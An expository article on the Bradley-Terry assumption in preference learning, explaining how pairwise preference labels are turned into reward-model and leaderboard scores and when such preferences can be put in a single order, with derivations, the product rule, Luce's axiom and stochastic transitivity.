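# The Bradley-Terry assumption in preference learning: when pairwise preferences can be put in one order

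## Pairwise preferences and the scores fitted to them

Preference learning turns choices between pairs of things into numerical scores. It is best known today for its use in training and ranking language models, the systems behind chatbots. Few people can consistently rate an answer seven out of ten rather than six, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect comparisons and fit a score to each answer, so that answers with higher scores tend to win. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Because the scores are numbers, they always put the answers in one order from highest to lowest, even when the preferences don't fit a single order.

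### Prompts, responses and labels

Each entry in a preference dataset has a prompt (the text a user types), two responses to it, and a label recording which one a judge chose. For example, the prompt might ask for an explanation of inflation that a child could follow. Response A tells a story about the price of sweets, response B defines a price index, and the judge picks A. Judges may be paid annotators, visitors to a website or language models.

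When many judges compare the same pair of responses, or one judge compares it many times, the labels often differ. The labels estimate a pairwise preference probability, p(A,B), which is the probability that a judge drawn from a stated source prefers response A to response B. The source must be stated because the probability depends on it; p(A,B) might be 0.8 among schoolteachers and 0.3 among economists. If every judge picks a side, p(A,B) + p(B,A) = 1. Judges sometimes decline to pick, and whoever compiles the data needs a rule for those cases. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and players of Atari games from people's choices between short video clips. They counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and dropped the pairs that people marked as incomparable.

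Labels vary partly because the same person may choose A one day and B another. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such lapses by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate, however large the difference between two clips.

People may also disagree with each other even when each of them is consistent. If 70 out of 100 annotators would always choose A and the other 30 would always choose B, then p(A,B) is 0.7 for an annotator picked at random. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) justify using the Bradley-Terry model for annotation this way in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In their account, the quality of the two responses and the annotator's personal bias together determine each choice, and the only randomness is in which annotator is picked.

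*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, presents language models as scalable substitutes for human judges, whose preferences are expensive to collect. When the judge is a language model, its answers can vary because it samples each word from a probability distribution. Given the same question about the same two responses, it can choose A on one run and B on the next. In this case, p(A,B) depends on the model, its instructions and its sampling settings. If the model always produces the most probable word instead of sampling, p(A,B) becomes 0 or 1.

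It is hard to tell from ordinary data which of these is at work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors compared responses and agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If p were the same for every pair, and two labelers chose independently, they would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which puts p at about 0.84. But labelers would have about the same agreement rate if they were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. The figure also doesn't distinguish labelers disagreeing with each other from a single labeler wavering. Separating those requires showing the same pair to the same person twice.

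A larger collection of votes leaves a similar gap. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous language models and vote for one. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 of these votes, on 52 models in 116 languages. Most of the decisive votes were cancelled out by opposite votes on the same two models (nearly two-thirds according to the abstract, 72% according to the introduction). This proves little by itself, because votes between equally good models would also cancel out, and Arena deliberately matches models of similar strength. But when they fitted separate scores to the votes in each language, the best and worst models were much further apart than in random groups of votes. Much of the apparent noise was therefore systematic. It is less clear that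 this reflects differences in taste, because voters in different languages read different responses, and a model may write worse Arabic than English. Arena does not release voters' identities, so it is also unknown how much of the disagreement comes from individual voters being inconsistent.

The usual methods treat each label as a noisy sample of a steadier underlying preference, whatever makes the labels vary. This true preference is called the golden preference, to distinguish it from any one label or a model's estimate. It may belong to one person or to a population, and the choice of population matters. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not any broader notion of human values.

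In simulations, the golden preference is whatever a chosen program computes. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their experiments with an artificial judge that always picked the clip with the higher reward in the underlying task. Sun and colleagues used existing reward models as annotators, where a reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score or reward. They added errors to the labels at rates from 5% to 38%, with more errors where two scores were close. Simulated judges are inexpensive and let a researcher check the result against a known truth. But a judge that compares scores ranks everything in one order by construction, so these experiments can measure how well a method recovers an existing order, but not whether people's preferences have one.

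### From handwriting and tournaments to chatbots

The idea is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that when people compare objects by weight, or samples of handwriting by quality, each object produces an impression that varies around a fixed value. The distance between two objects' values can then be inferred from how often people favour one over the other. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for calculating players' strengths from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the same formula in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, and it took their names. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choices among any number of options, in which people pick each option with a probability proportional to its value. With two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Thurstone's model differs from Bradley-Terry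 mainly in using a normal curve, rather than a logistic one, to convert a difference in value into a probability. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), a paper on evaluating AI models, lists the World Chess Federation and the European Go Federation among the Bradley-Terry model's users.

Christiano and colleagues trained machines from preferences on far more complex behaviour than earlier work had. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the one they preferred. One neural network learned a reward from these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, and another learned to act to earn that reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without a hand-written reward.

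Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the recipe to the language model GPT-3, after others had tried it on narrower tasks such as summarising text. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by their labelers. Then they had labelers rank the model's responses, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make high-scoring responses more likely. Labelers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the recipe to self-driving vehicles. Annotators indicate which of two simulated drives was more ethical, and the paper fits a reward to their answers with the same formula.

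### Leaderboards and reward models

Sun and colleagues compare two quite different uses of this formula. One is the leaderboard, where whole language models receive the scores. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who built the Arena site and describe it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), chose pairwise votes because they saw no easy way to get a large and varied public to use one grading scale. In January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. Sun and colleagues give later figures of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per model on average. Spread evenly, that would be about 200 votes for each of the 8,385 possible pairs, enough to estimate each p(A,B) to within a few percentage points by simple counting. In practice, the site concentrates votes on closely matched models. Here p(A,B) is an average over voters, prompts and the responses that the two models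 happened to give.

Leaderboards have grown since. Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), an Iranian news agency's account of Arena's rankings, puts the text leaderboard of 21 August 2026 at more than 7.9 million votes and 394 models. That averages about 40,000 votes per model but only about 100 per pair, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. New models have far fewer votes. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology site, shows that the ten highest models in mid-November 2026 had between 4,273 votes, for the newly added Gemini 4 Carbon, and 84,375, for Claude Opus 4.6.

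Even with so many votes, ranking models by their average win rates would make a model that had met mostly weak opponents look stronger than it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this as the naive method. Bradley-Terry scores correct for the strength of each model's opponents. The correction depends on unbiased sampling of the comparisons and on a chain of matchups that links every model to every other, directly or through other models.

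For a reward model, the items are single responses, and each has far less comparison data than a model on a leaderboard. In a typical dataset of N responses, each response is compared with one other, once, which gives N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum for recovering N separate scores from random comparisons, which grows in proportion to N log N. Ignoring constants, the minimum for 130 models is about 600 comparisons, and a leaderboard has thousands of times more than that. For 80,000 responses the minimum is about 900,000, while the dataset has 40,000.

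Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not help, because no chain of matchups connects one pair to another. A pair's label doesn't show how the winner would fare against the winner of any other pair, or how large its margin of victory was. The connection has to come from features of the prompts and responses. The developer represents each prompt and response by an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the content of the text, and trains a network on all the comparisons together to map embeddings to scores. The network can then score a response that nobody has ever compared, much as a sports analyst rates a new team from its line-up and funding. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, the differences between the network's scores approach the true differences. They assume that true scores exist and that the labels come from them.

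Some reward datasets are less sparse. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers four to nine responses to each prompt and asked them to rank the responses. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons, with each response compared to three to eight others. But comparisons taken from a ranking cannot form a cycle, so their consistency comes from the form of the question and is not evidence of what the same labeler would have chosen pair by pair.

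Leaderboard votes give a separate estimate of p(A,B) for each well-sampled pair, which we can compare with the fitted scores to test whether an order exists. In a dataset with one label per pair, a single yes or no is too little to estimate p(A,B) for that pair, so the test requires using the items' features or collecting new labels.

### What the order is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With N set at 500, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, scoring takes 500 evaluations, while comparing every pair would take 124,750. Scores also guarantee that there is a top response to select. If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, none of the three is best, and the winner of a knockout contest depends on which two are compared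 first.

Training toward higher scores also needs an order. In each round, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model toward the kind that scored well. If most judges preferred C to A, B to C, and A to B, training that followed their preferences could move from responses like A to responses like C, then to B and back to A, with no overall gain. A reward rules this out because a number can't rise at every step and return to its starting value.

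In best-of-N sampling, any scores that rank the responses correctly will select the same response as the true scores. Sun and colleagues therefore make correct ordering the goal of reward modelling, rather than accurate probabilities. Training can also depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Scores that widened some gaps and narrowed others would change the balance between reward and penalty, even if they ranked every response correctly.

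Anyone with a set of pairwise preferences has two questions to settle before relying on scores fitted to them. Can the responses be put in a single order, with A above B whenever p(A,B) exceeds one half? And do the probabilities also determine how far apart A and B should be? Fitting the scores doesn't answer either question, because the software returns a score for every response whatever the answers are.

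## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response A a positive number u(A), its strength. The probability of preferring A to B is A's share of the two strengths:

p(A,B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

A response of strength 3 therefore beats a response of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Developers of reward models usually work with the logarithm of the strength, r(A) = log u(A), and this is the number they call the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by u(A) gives the formula in terms of scores:

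p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the scores are equal. If responses A, B and C have scores 1, 0.5 and 0, judges prefer A to B with probability 0.62, and B to C with the same probability, because both gaps are 0.5. They prefer A to C, a gap of 1, with probability 0.73. A gap of 2 would give 0.88, and a gap of 3 would give 0.95.

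The odds p(A,B)/(1 − p(A,B)) simplify to u(A)/u(B), so the score difference is the logarithm of the odds. The probabilities depend only on score differences, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of them, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. If judges only compare responses to the same prompt, their choices also can't show that a response scoring 4 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another.

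### Scores plus noise

The usual explanation for why choices should follow this particular curve builds on Thurstone's idea that a judge's impression of a response varies. Suppose the judge's impression of response A is X(A) = r(A) + noise, with independent noise for each response, and the judge picks the response with the higher impression. The distribution of the noise then determines the formula for the choice probabilities.

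Bradley-Terry follows if the noise has a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that such noise is at most t is exp(−e^(−t)). The derivation takes four steps:

1. X(A) is at most x when the noise is at most x − r(A). This has probability exp(−e^(−(x − r(A)))), which equals exp(−u(A)·e^(−x)) because u(A) = e^(r(A)).
2. Let T(A) = e^(−X(A)). A higher impression means a smaller T(A), so the judge prefers A to B exactly when T(A) is less than T(B). By step 1, T(A) exceeds t with probability exp(−u(A)·t). It behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate u(A), and the comparison becomes a race between two such events.
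3. The density of T(A) at time t is u(A)·exp(−u(A)·t), and the probability that T(B) is larger than t is exp(−u(B)·t). Multiplying them and adding up over all times gives p(A,B) = ∫ u(A)·exp(−(u(A) + u(B))·t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.
4. The integral of exp(−ct) over that range is 1/c, so p(A,B) = u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)).

Thurstone's model uses Gaussian noise of variance σ². The difference X(A) − X(B) is then also Gaussian, with mean r(A) − r(B) and variance 2σ². It is positive with probability Φ((r(A) − r(B))/(σ√2)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

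Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for choosing between Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry. Suppose an impression is made up of many small stimuli. If the judge responds to their average, the noise is approximately Gaussian and Thurstone's model follows. If the judge responds to the strongest one, the noise follows one of three extreme-value distributions, the best known being the Gumbel, and all three lead to Bradley-Terry. It is hard to say which of these is closer to what happens when someone reads two answers about inflation.

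The choice between the two models rarely matters. Hamilton and colleagues note that they are usually very similar once fitted. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.62 each, as in the example above, A beats C with probability 0.734 under Thurstone's model and 0.731 under Bradley-Terry. Telling the models apart would take roughly 100,000 comparisons of A with C. The models differ more when pairs are lopsided. If A beats B and B beats C nine times out of ten each, C should beat A about once in 82 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 190 under Thurstone's model.

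Even if the formula fits well, the noise may not be Gumbel, since other assumptions produce the same probabilities for pairs. For example, the probabilities are the same if the impression of each response A follows an exponential distribution with average u(A). Hamilton and colleagues also derive the model by maximising entropy, which roughly means adding as few assumptions as possible, while requiring each item's expected number of wins to match its actual number. This derivation is a reason to use Bradley-Terry as a default, but it isn't evidence that judges behave as the model describes.

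The Gumbel derivation requires the noise to have the same distribution for every response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops this requirement. Its reward model outputs a probability for each possible rating of a response, so the distribution can have two peaks if half the annotators love the response and half hate it. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every response's quality has a Gumbel distribution of the same fixed shape.

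If the distribution of quality can have any shape, pairwise preferences can form a cycle. Suppose A's quality is 2, 4 or 9, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7, with each value equally likely. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three have an average quality of 5, and no Bradley-Terry scores can produce these probabilities.

### What the model assumes about annotators

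Sun and colleagues express the noise interpretation as three assumptions about the people who label preference data. The first is that every response to a prompt has a fixed true score, which doesn't depend on who is judging or which response it is compared with.

They then assume that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's true score and picks the response with the higher total. The bias doesn't depend on which other response is in the pair, so each annotator has one total for each response and ranks them all consistently. An annotator who compares A with B on accuracy but B with C on tone doesn't fit this assumption.

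The remaining assumption is that the difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution for every prompt and pair of responses. An annotator prefers A to B when r(A) − r(B) is greater than the bias for B minus the bias for A. The probability of this is therefore the logistic function of r(A) − r(B), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

If the biases for individual responses are independent Gumbel variables of equal spread, the bias difference is logistic for every pair. Sun and colleagues address an apparent problem with this. The difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. These two differences aren't independent, however, because both contain the bias for B.

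It is implausible that the biases are independent when two responses resemble each other. Let A be an essay in a lively style, A′ the same essay with one spelling mistake, and B an essay in a sober style. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer A to A′, and they split evenly between A and B. Under the model, A and B are then equally strong and 19 times as strong as A′, so only 5% of annotators should prefer A′ to B. The true figure is probably close to 50%, because most people who like the lively style would surely put up with a spelling mistake. An annotator's biases for A and A′ are nearly the same because the essays share a style, but the model treats them as independent.

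Sun and colleagues point out that the same formula follows if annotators have fixed scores and the randomness arises in each comparison. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether labels vary because people disagree with each other or because each person is inconsistent.

### The product rule

The Bradley-Terry assumption can also be stated without mentioning scores or noise. Write o(A,B) for the odds p(A,B)/(1 − p(A,B)). The product rule requires the odds around any closed loop of responses to multiply to 1. For three responses, this means

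o(A,B) · o(B,C) · o(C,A) = 1

If every pair has a probability and none of them is 0 or 1, the product rule holds exactly when Bradley-Terry scores exist. One direction is a matter of cancelling. If scores exist, o(A,B) = u(A)/u(B), so the product around the loop is

(u(A)/u(B)) · (u(B)/u(C)) · (u(C)/u(A)) = 1

Each strength appears once on the top and once on the bottom. The same happens in longer loops.

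For the other direction, suppose the product rule holds. Choose any response Z as a reference, set u(Z) = 1, and let u(A) = o(A,Z) for every other response A. For any two of these, A and B, the loop from A to B to Z and back to A gives

o(A,B) · o(B,Z) · o(Z,A) = 1

Since o(Z,A) = 1/o(A,Z), this rearranges to o(A,B) = o(A,Z)/o(B,Z) = u(A)/u(B), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Choosing a different Z would multiply all the strengths by the same constant, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

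Odds that obey the product rule are like exchange rates in a market without arbitrage, where changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars never makes a profit. Hamilton and colleagues trace the rule to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good on rating chess players. They also cite a 1983 argument by Thomas Jech, who imagined comparing A with C only through a third item B. A wins if it beats B and B beats C, C wins if both results go the other way, and any other combination is undecided. The odds of A winning are then o(A,B) · o(B,C), as the product rule requires. Jech thought this led to the one correct way of comparing teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold. His argument gives a way to infer a missing comparison, but it can't establish that judges comparing A and C directly would agree with the inference.

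Multiplying out the odds gives another way to read the rule:

p(A,B) · p(B,C) · p(C,A) = p(A,C) · p(C,B) · p(B,A)

If a separate judge labels each of the three pairs, the model makes a cycle equally likely in either direction. Cycles in individual labels can be common even when the model is exactly true. With scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, each direction has a probability of 0.104, so about 21% of such triples of labels form a cycle.

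Reversing a cycle of results does not change the Bradley-Terry fit. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results leaves each response with the same number of wins. Under Bradley-Terry, the win totals and the number of times each pair was compared contain all the information in the data about the scores. Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that Bradley-Terry is the only model of this kind in which win totals are enough.

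### How much the rule excludes

With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and without an assumption, each pair could have any preference probability. Bradley-Terry has n − 1 free score differences, since one score can be fixed at zero. Three responses have three probabilities and two free differences, so one probability follows from the other two. A leaderboard of 130 models has 8,385 pairs but only 129 free differences, so Bradley-Terry determines 8,256 of the probabilities once the rest are known.

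In the example with scores 1, 0.5 and 0, the odds of A over B and of B over C are both 1.65. Their product, 2.72, is the odds of A over C, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. If judges preferred A to C with probability 0.6 or 0.9 instead, no scores would reproduce all three probabilities. A majority would still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the order would still be A, B, C.

Pooling two groups of judges can break the product rule even when each group fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Suppose half the judges have scores of 2, 0 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have scores of 2, 2 and 0. Across all judges, A beats B with probability 0.69, B beats C with probability 0.69, and A beats C with probability 0.88. Given the first two probabilities, the product rule would require the third to be 0.83. The mismatch arises even though both groups agree that A is better than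 C.

Tables of comparisons often have missing pairs. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, prove that the product rule still characterises the model in this case, provided it holds on every closed loop in the data. Checking triples is then not enough. If judges have compared A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but not A with C or B with D, there are no triples to check and the loop of four is the only constraint. If the data contain no loops, some set of scores will fit whatever the probabilities are. This happens when every response is compared only with one reference response, a common design in experimental economics and psychology, and when each response appears in a single pair, as in the typical reward dataset.

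Probabilities of 0 and 1 need separate treatment. If every judge prefers A to B, or a language model that doesn't sample picks A every time, the odds are infinite and no finite score difference can produce them. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm handle this by letting an option drop out of any comparison it never wins, and they apply the product rule only to loops in which every choice could go either way. For pairwise choices, their extension accepts even a judge who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no loop remains to be checked. Data from deterministic judges therefore need a direct check for cycles.

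### Luce's choice axiom and near-duplicates

Luce arrived at the same formula by thinking about choices from longer lists. His choice axiom concerns a list T and a shorter list S drawn from it. For any item A in S, the probability of choosing A from T should equal the probability that the choice from T falls in S, multiplied by the probability of choosing A from S alone. It is as if the person first narrowed T down to S and then chose from S. Luce thought this reasonable for simple decisions, but he accepted that in complex ones the result probably depends on how people group the options along the way.

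Dividing the equation for A by the same equation for B shows that the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both lists. Adding or removing other options therefore doesn't change the odds between A and B, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If S contains only A and B, their pairwise odds equal the ratio of their probabilities in the full list. Using these full-list probabilities as strengths gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

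Near-duplicates are the standard counterexample. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine guessing a person's favourite pet with one of three messages, "dog", "cat" or "feline". Half of the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each win half the time in a direct comparison. Giving the messages equal strengths fits this, but it also predicts that each would win a third of the time if all three were offered. In reality, adding a synonym for "cat" wouldn't change which pet people prefer, so "dog" would keep its half, and "cat" and "feline" would get a quarter each.

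Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on answers to questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers, and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. When annotators mostly preferred GPT-4's answers and chose between one answer from each model, the reward model correctly gave GPT-4 higher scores. When they chose among one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it could give GPT-3.5 higher scores, although the annotators' preferences hadn't changed. Vote splitting is enough to explain the reversal. If 70% of annotators want an informative answer and divide evenly among the three, each gets about 23% of the choices, while the short answer gets 30%.

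Xu and colleagues consider the flaw much less pronounced in ordinary pairwise data. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm observe that pairs alone can't contradict Luce's axiom, because the axiom relates a choice from one list to a choice from a shorter one, and a list shorter than a pair offers no choice. The pet example also causes no problem in pairs, since all three probabilities are one half and equal scores fit them. But this depends on people being indifferent between "cat" and "feline". In the example of the misspelled essay, nearly everyone prefers one near-duplicate to the other, and the product rule fails even though people only choose between two responses at a time.

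### When winners and losers come from separate sources

A dataset can satisfy the model for reasons that have nothing to do with how people choose. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the data themselves: rows that each contain a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. Let P(A,B) be the probability that a row for a given prompt has A as the winner and B as the loser. Among the rows that contain both, A wins with probability

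p(A,B) = P(A,B) / (P(A,B) + P(B,A))

The odds that A is preferred to B are P(A,B)/P(B,A). Bradley-Terry scores exist exactly when there is a positive function h of a single response such that these odds equal h(A)/h(B) for every pair in the data. Here h(A) is the strength of A.

Pukdee and colleagues then identify a way of producing data that guarantees it. Suppose that for each prompt, one source supplies the winner and another supplies the loser, independently of each other. Let w(A) be the probability that the first source produces A, and l(A) the probability that the second does. A row with A winning and B losing has probability w(A) · l(B), so the odds are

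(w(A) · l(B)) / (w(B) · l(A)) = (w(A)/l(A)) / (w(B)/l(B))

Preferences have the form the Bradley-Terry model requires when the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two fixed sources. The score of response A is log(w(A)/l(A)), where w(A) and l(A) are the probabilities that the winning and losing sources produce A. For example, suppose the winning source produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the losing source produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The strengths, w/l, are 2.5, 1 and 0.4, so the model gives A a 0.86 probability of beating C. This matches the expected share of A-C pairs in which A wins, 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04).

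Developers sometimes build data this way, taking the "good" responses from one generator and the "bad" ones from another. Such data satisfies the Bradley-Terry assumption by design, without any judge comparing two responses. The scores fitted to it measure how much more likely a response is to come from the good generator than from the bad one. If the good generator writes longer answers, length will raise the score even if no reader prefers longer answers.

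Conversely, if the pairwise probabilities fit Bradley-Terry, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same probabilities. The winners and losers in the actual dataset may not be independent, because pairwise probabilities don't determine how often each pair appears.

The strengths of the winning and losing responses can be statistically dependent even when the Bradley-Terry model is true. Suppose, as in ordinary annotation, that a language model writes two responses, and that a judge who follows Bradley-Terry exactly picks one. A strong loser suggests an even stronger winner, since a weak response would seldom have beaten it.

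Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence, such as when someone creates the winning response by editing the losing one, as a warning that the model may not fit. Their theorem only partly supports this warning, because independence guarantees that scores exist but dependence doesn't rule them out. Showing that no scores exist requires a loop of comparisons whose odds don't multiply to 1.

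## Why the assumption puts all responses in one order

Under the Bradley-Terry model, most judges prefer A to B exactly when A has the higher score. This is because p(A,B) is the logistic function of the score difference r(A) - r(B), which increases with the difference and equals one half when the scores are equal.

The majority relation places A above B when p(A,B) exceeds one half, which therefore happens exactly when r(A) > r(B). The relation is complete because two scores are either equal or one is larger. It is also transitive because r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) together give r(A) > r(C). So if most judges prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C. Responses with equal scores tie and share a place in the order.

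This argument uses very little of the formula. Any increasing curve that passes through one half at zero, such as the cumulative normal curve in Thurstone's model, would give the same order.

### When an order exists

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, drop the Bradley-Terry formula and require only that r(A) > r(B) whenever p(A,B) is above one half. They prove that, for finitely many responses with no ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, a loop in which a majority prefers each response to the next.

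A cycle from A to B to C and back to A rules out scores, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle, and say that one response beats another when a majority prefers it. We can build the scores as follows:

1. Start at any response. If some other response beats it, move to that one, and keep going.
2. This walk must stop. With finitely many responses, an endless walk would return to a response it had already visited, and the responses along the way would form a cycle.
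3. The walk stops at a response that nothing beats. Since there are no ties, it beats all the others. Give it the highest score.
4. Set it aside and do the same with the remaining responses, giving the next score down each time.

Each response can be scored by the number of other responses it beats. If the preferences contain no cycles, every response scores higher than those it beats, and the scores of n responses run from n − 1 down to 0. If two responses have the same score, the preferences must therefore contain a cycle.

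Liu and colleagues also show that if there are no ties, any cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three responses. Let A beat B in this cycle, and let Z be the response that beats A. If Z beat B, we could leave out A and get a shorter cycle. So B beats Z, which makes A, B and Z a cycle of three. When every pair has a majority, checking triples is therefore enough to tell whether the responses can be put in one order, but it isn't enough to check the product rule when pairs are missing.

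Ties complicate both results. Suppose four annotators rank four responses, from best to worst, as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Three of the four prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, which is a cycle. But they split evenly on A against C and on B against D, so no three responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues point out that an odd number of annotators rules out ties.

Ties can also prevent a consistent scoring when there is no cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example in which judges split evenly between A and B and between A and C, but prefer B to C with probability 0.7. If tied responses must have equal scores, B and C must both have the same score as A, which contradicts the majority for B over C. If judges chose A with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5 in the first two pairs, the order would be B, C, A. No finite number of votes can show that a split is exactly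 even, so this case matters more for the theorems than for data.

Saying that many responses can be put in one order is a substantial claim. Three responses have three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of majority preferences, and two of these are cycles. Si notes that, in general, n! of the 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns for n responses give an order. That is 24 out of 64 for four responses and about one in ten million for ten, so an order among ten responses is unlikely to be due to chance.

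### From weak transitivity to the product rule

An order depends only on which side of one half each probability falls. Stronger conditions also restrict how large the probabilities are. Suppose p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, defines three conditions on p(A,C):

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least one half.
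- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger of the two.

Each condition implies the ones above it, and Bradley-Terry implies all three. If r(A) ≥ r(B) ≥ r(C), the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. Since the logistic function rises with the gap, p(A,C) is at least as large as p(A,B) and p(B,C). The product rule goes further and fixes p(A,C) exactly. These examples separate the conditions:

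| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Conditions that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | None; A, B and C form a cycle |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | Weak |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Weak and moderate |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Weak, moderate and strong |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 | All three and the product rule |

A probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69. The row that separates moderate from strong transitivity needs two different probabilities, because if both were 0.6, the smaller and the larger would be equal. The majority order is A, B, C in every row except the top one.

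Real choices often resemble the middle row. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an experiment by Lea and Ryan in which female túngara frogs chose between the calls of three males. They chose B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%. The last figure meets the 63% minimum for moderate transitivity but not the 84% minimum for strong transitivity.

In another of their examples, Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. The inmates picked the larger one 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% when the shapes were very different. They split evenly between the two equal ones. This violates strong transitivity, even though each rectangle has a single true score, its area. The same difference in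 area was harder to see when the shapes were very different.

He and Natenzon show that moderate transitivity is exactly what this kind of difficulty produces. In their model,

p(A,B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A,B))

Here u is a score (not the Bradley-Terry strength), F is any increasing curve with F(−x) = 1 − F(x), and d(A,B) measures how different the two options are. The differences must behave like distances, so d(A,C) can't be greater than d(A,B) + d(B,C). If A is above B and B is above C, the fraction for A and C is then at least

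((u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C))) / (d(A,B) + d(B,C))

This lies between the fractions for A and B and for B and C, so p(A,C) is at least the smaller of the two probabilities. The harder part of their result is the converse, that every moderately transitive set of probabilities has such a u and d. (They use a slightly stricter definition that excludes a borderline case of equality, which finite data can't detect.)

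The other two conditions have similar results. Si describes weak transitivity as the same model without the restriction on distances. For the row with 0.55, if F is logistic and the scores are 2, 1 and 0, then d(A,B) and d(B,C) are each about 2.5 and d(A,C) is about 10, so comparing A with C would have to be twice as hard as the other two comparisons combined. Strong transitivity, with strict inequalities where the given probabilities are above one half, corresponds to a model without d, in which p(A,B) rises with A's score and falls with B's.

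The stronger conditions narrow the range of possible probabilities. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.95 each, weak transitivity still allows A to beat C with probability 0.51, which seems implausible. Moderate transitivity requires at least 0.95. He and Natenzon measure the difference by fixing the order of the options and counting how many rankings of the pairs, from most to least lopsided, each condition permits. For three options, moderate transitivity permits two-thirds of the rankings that weak transitivity does. For five options, it permits fewer than one in 17.

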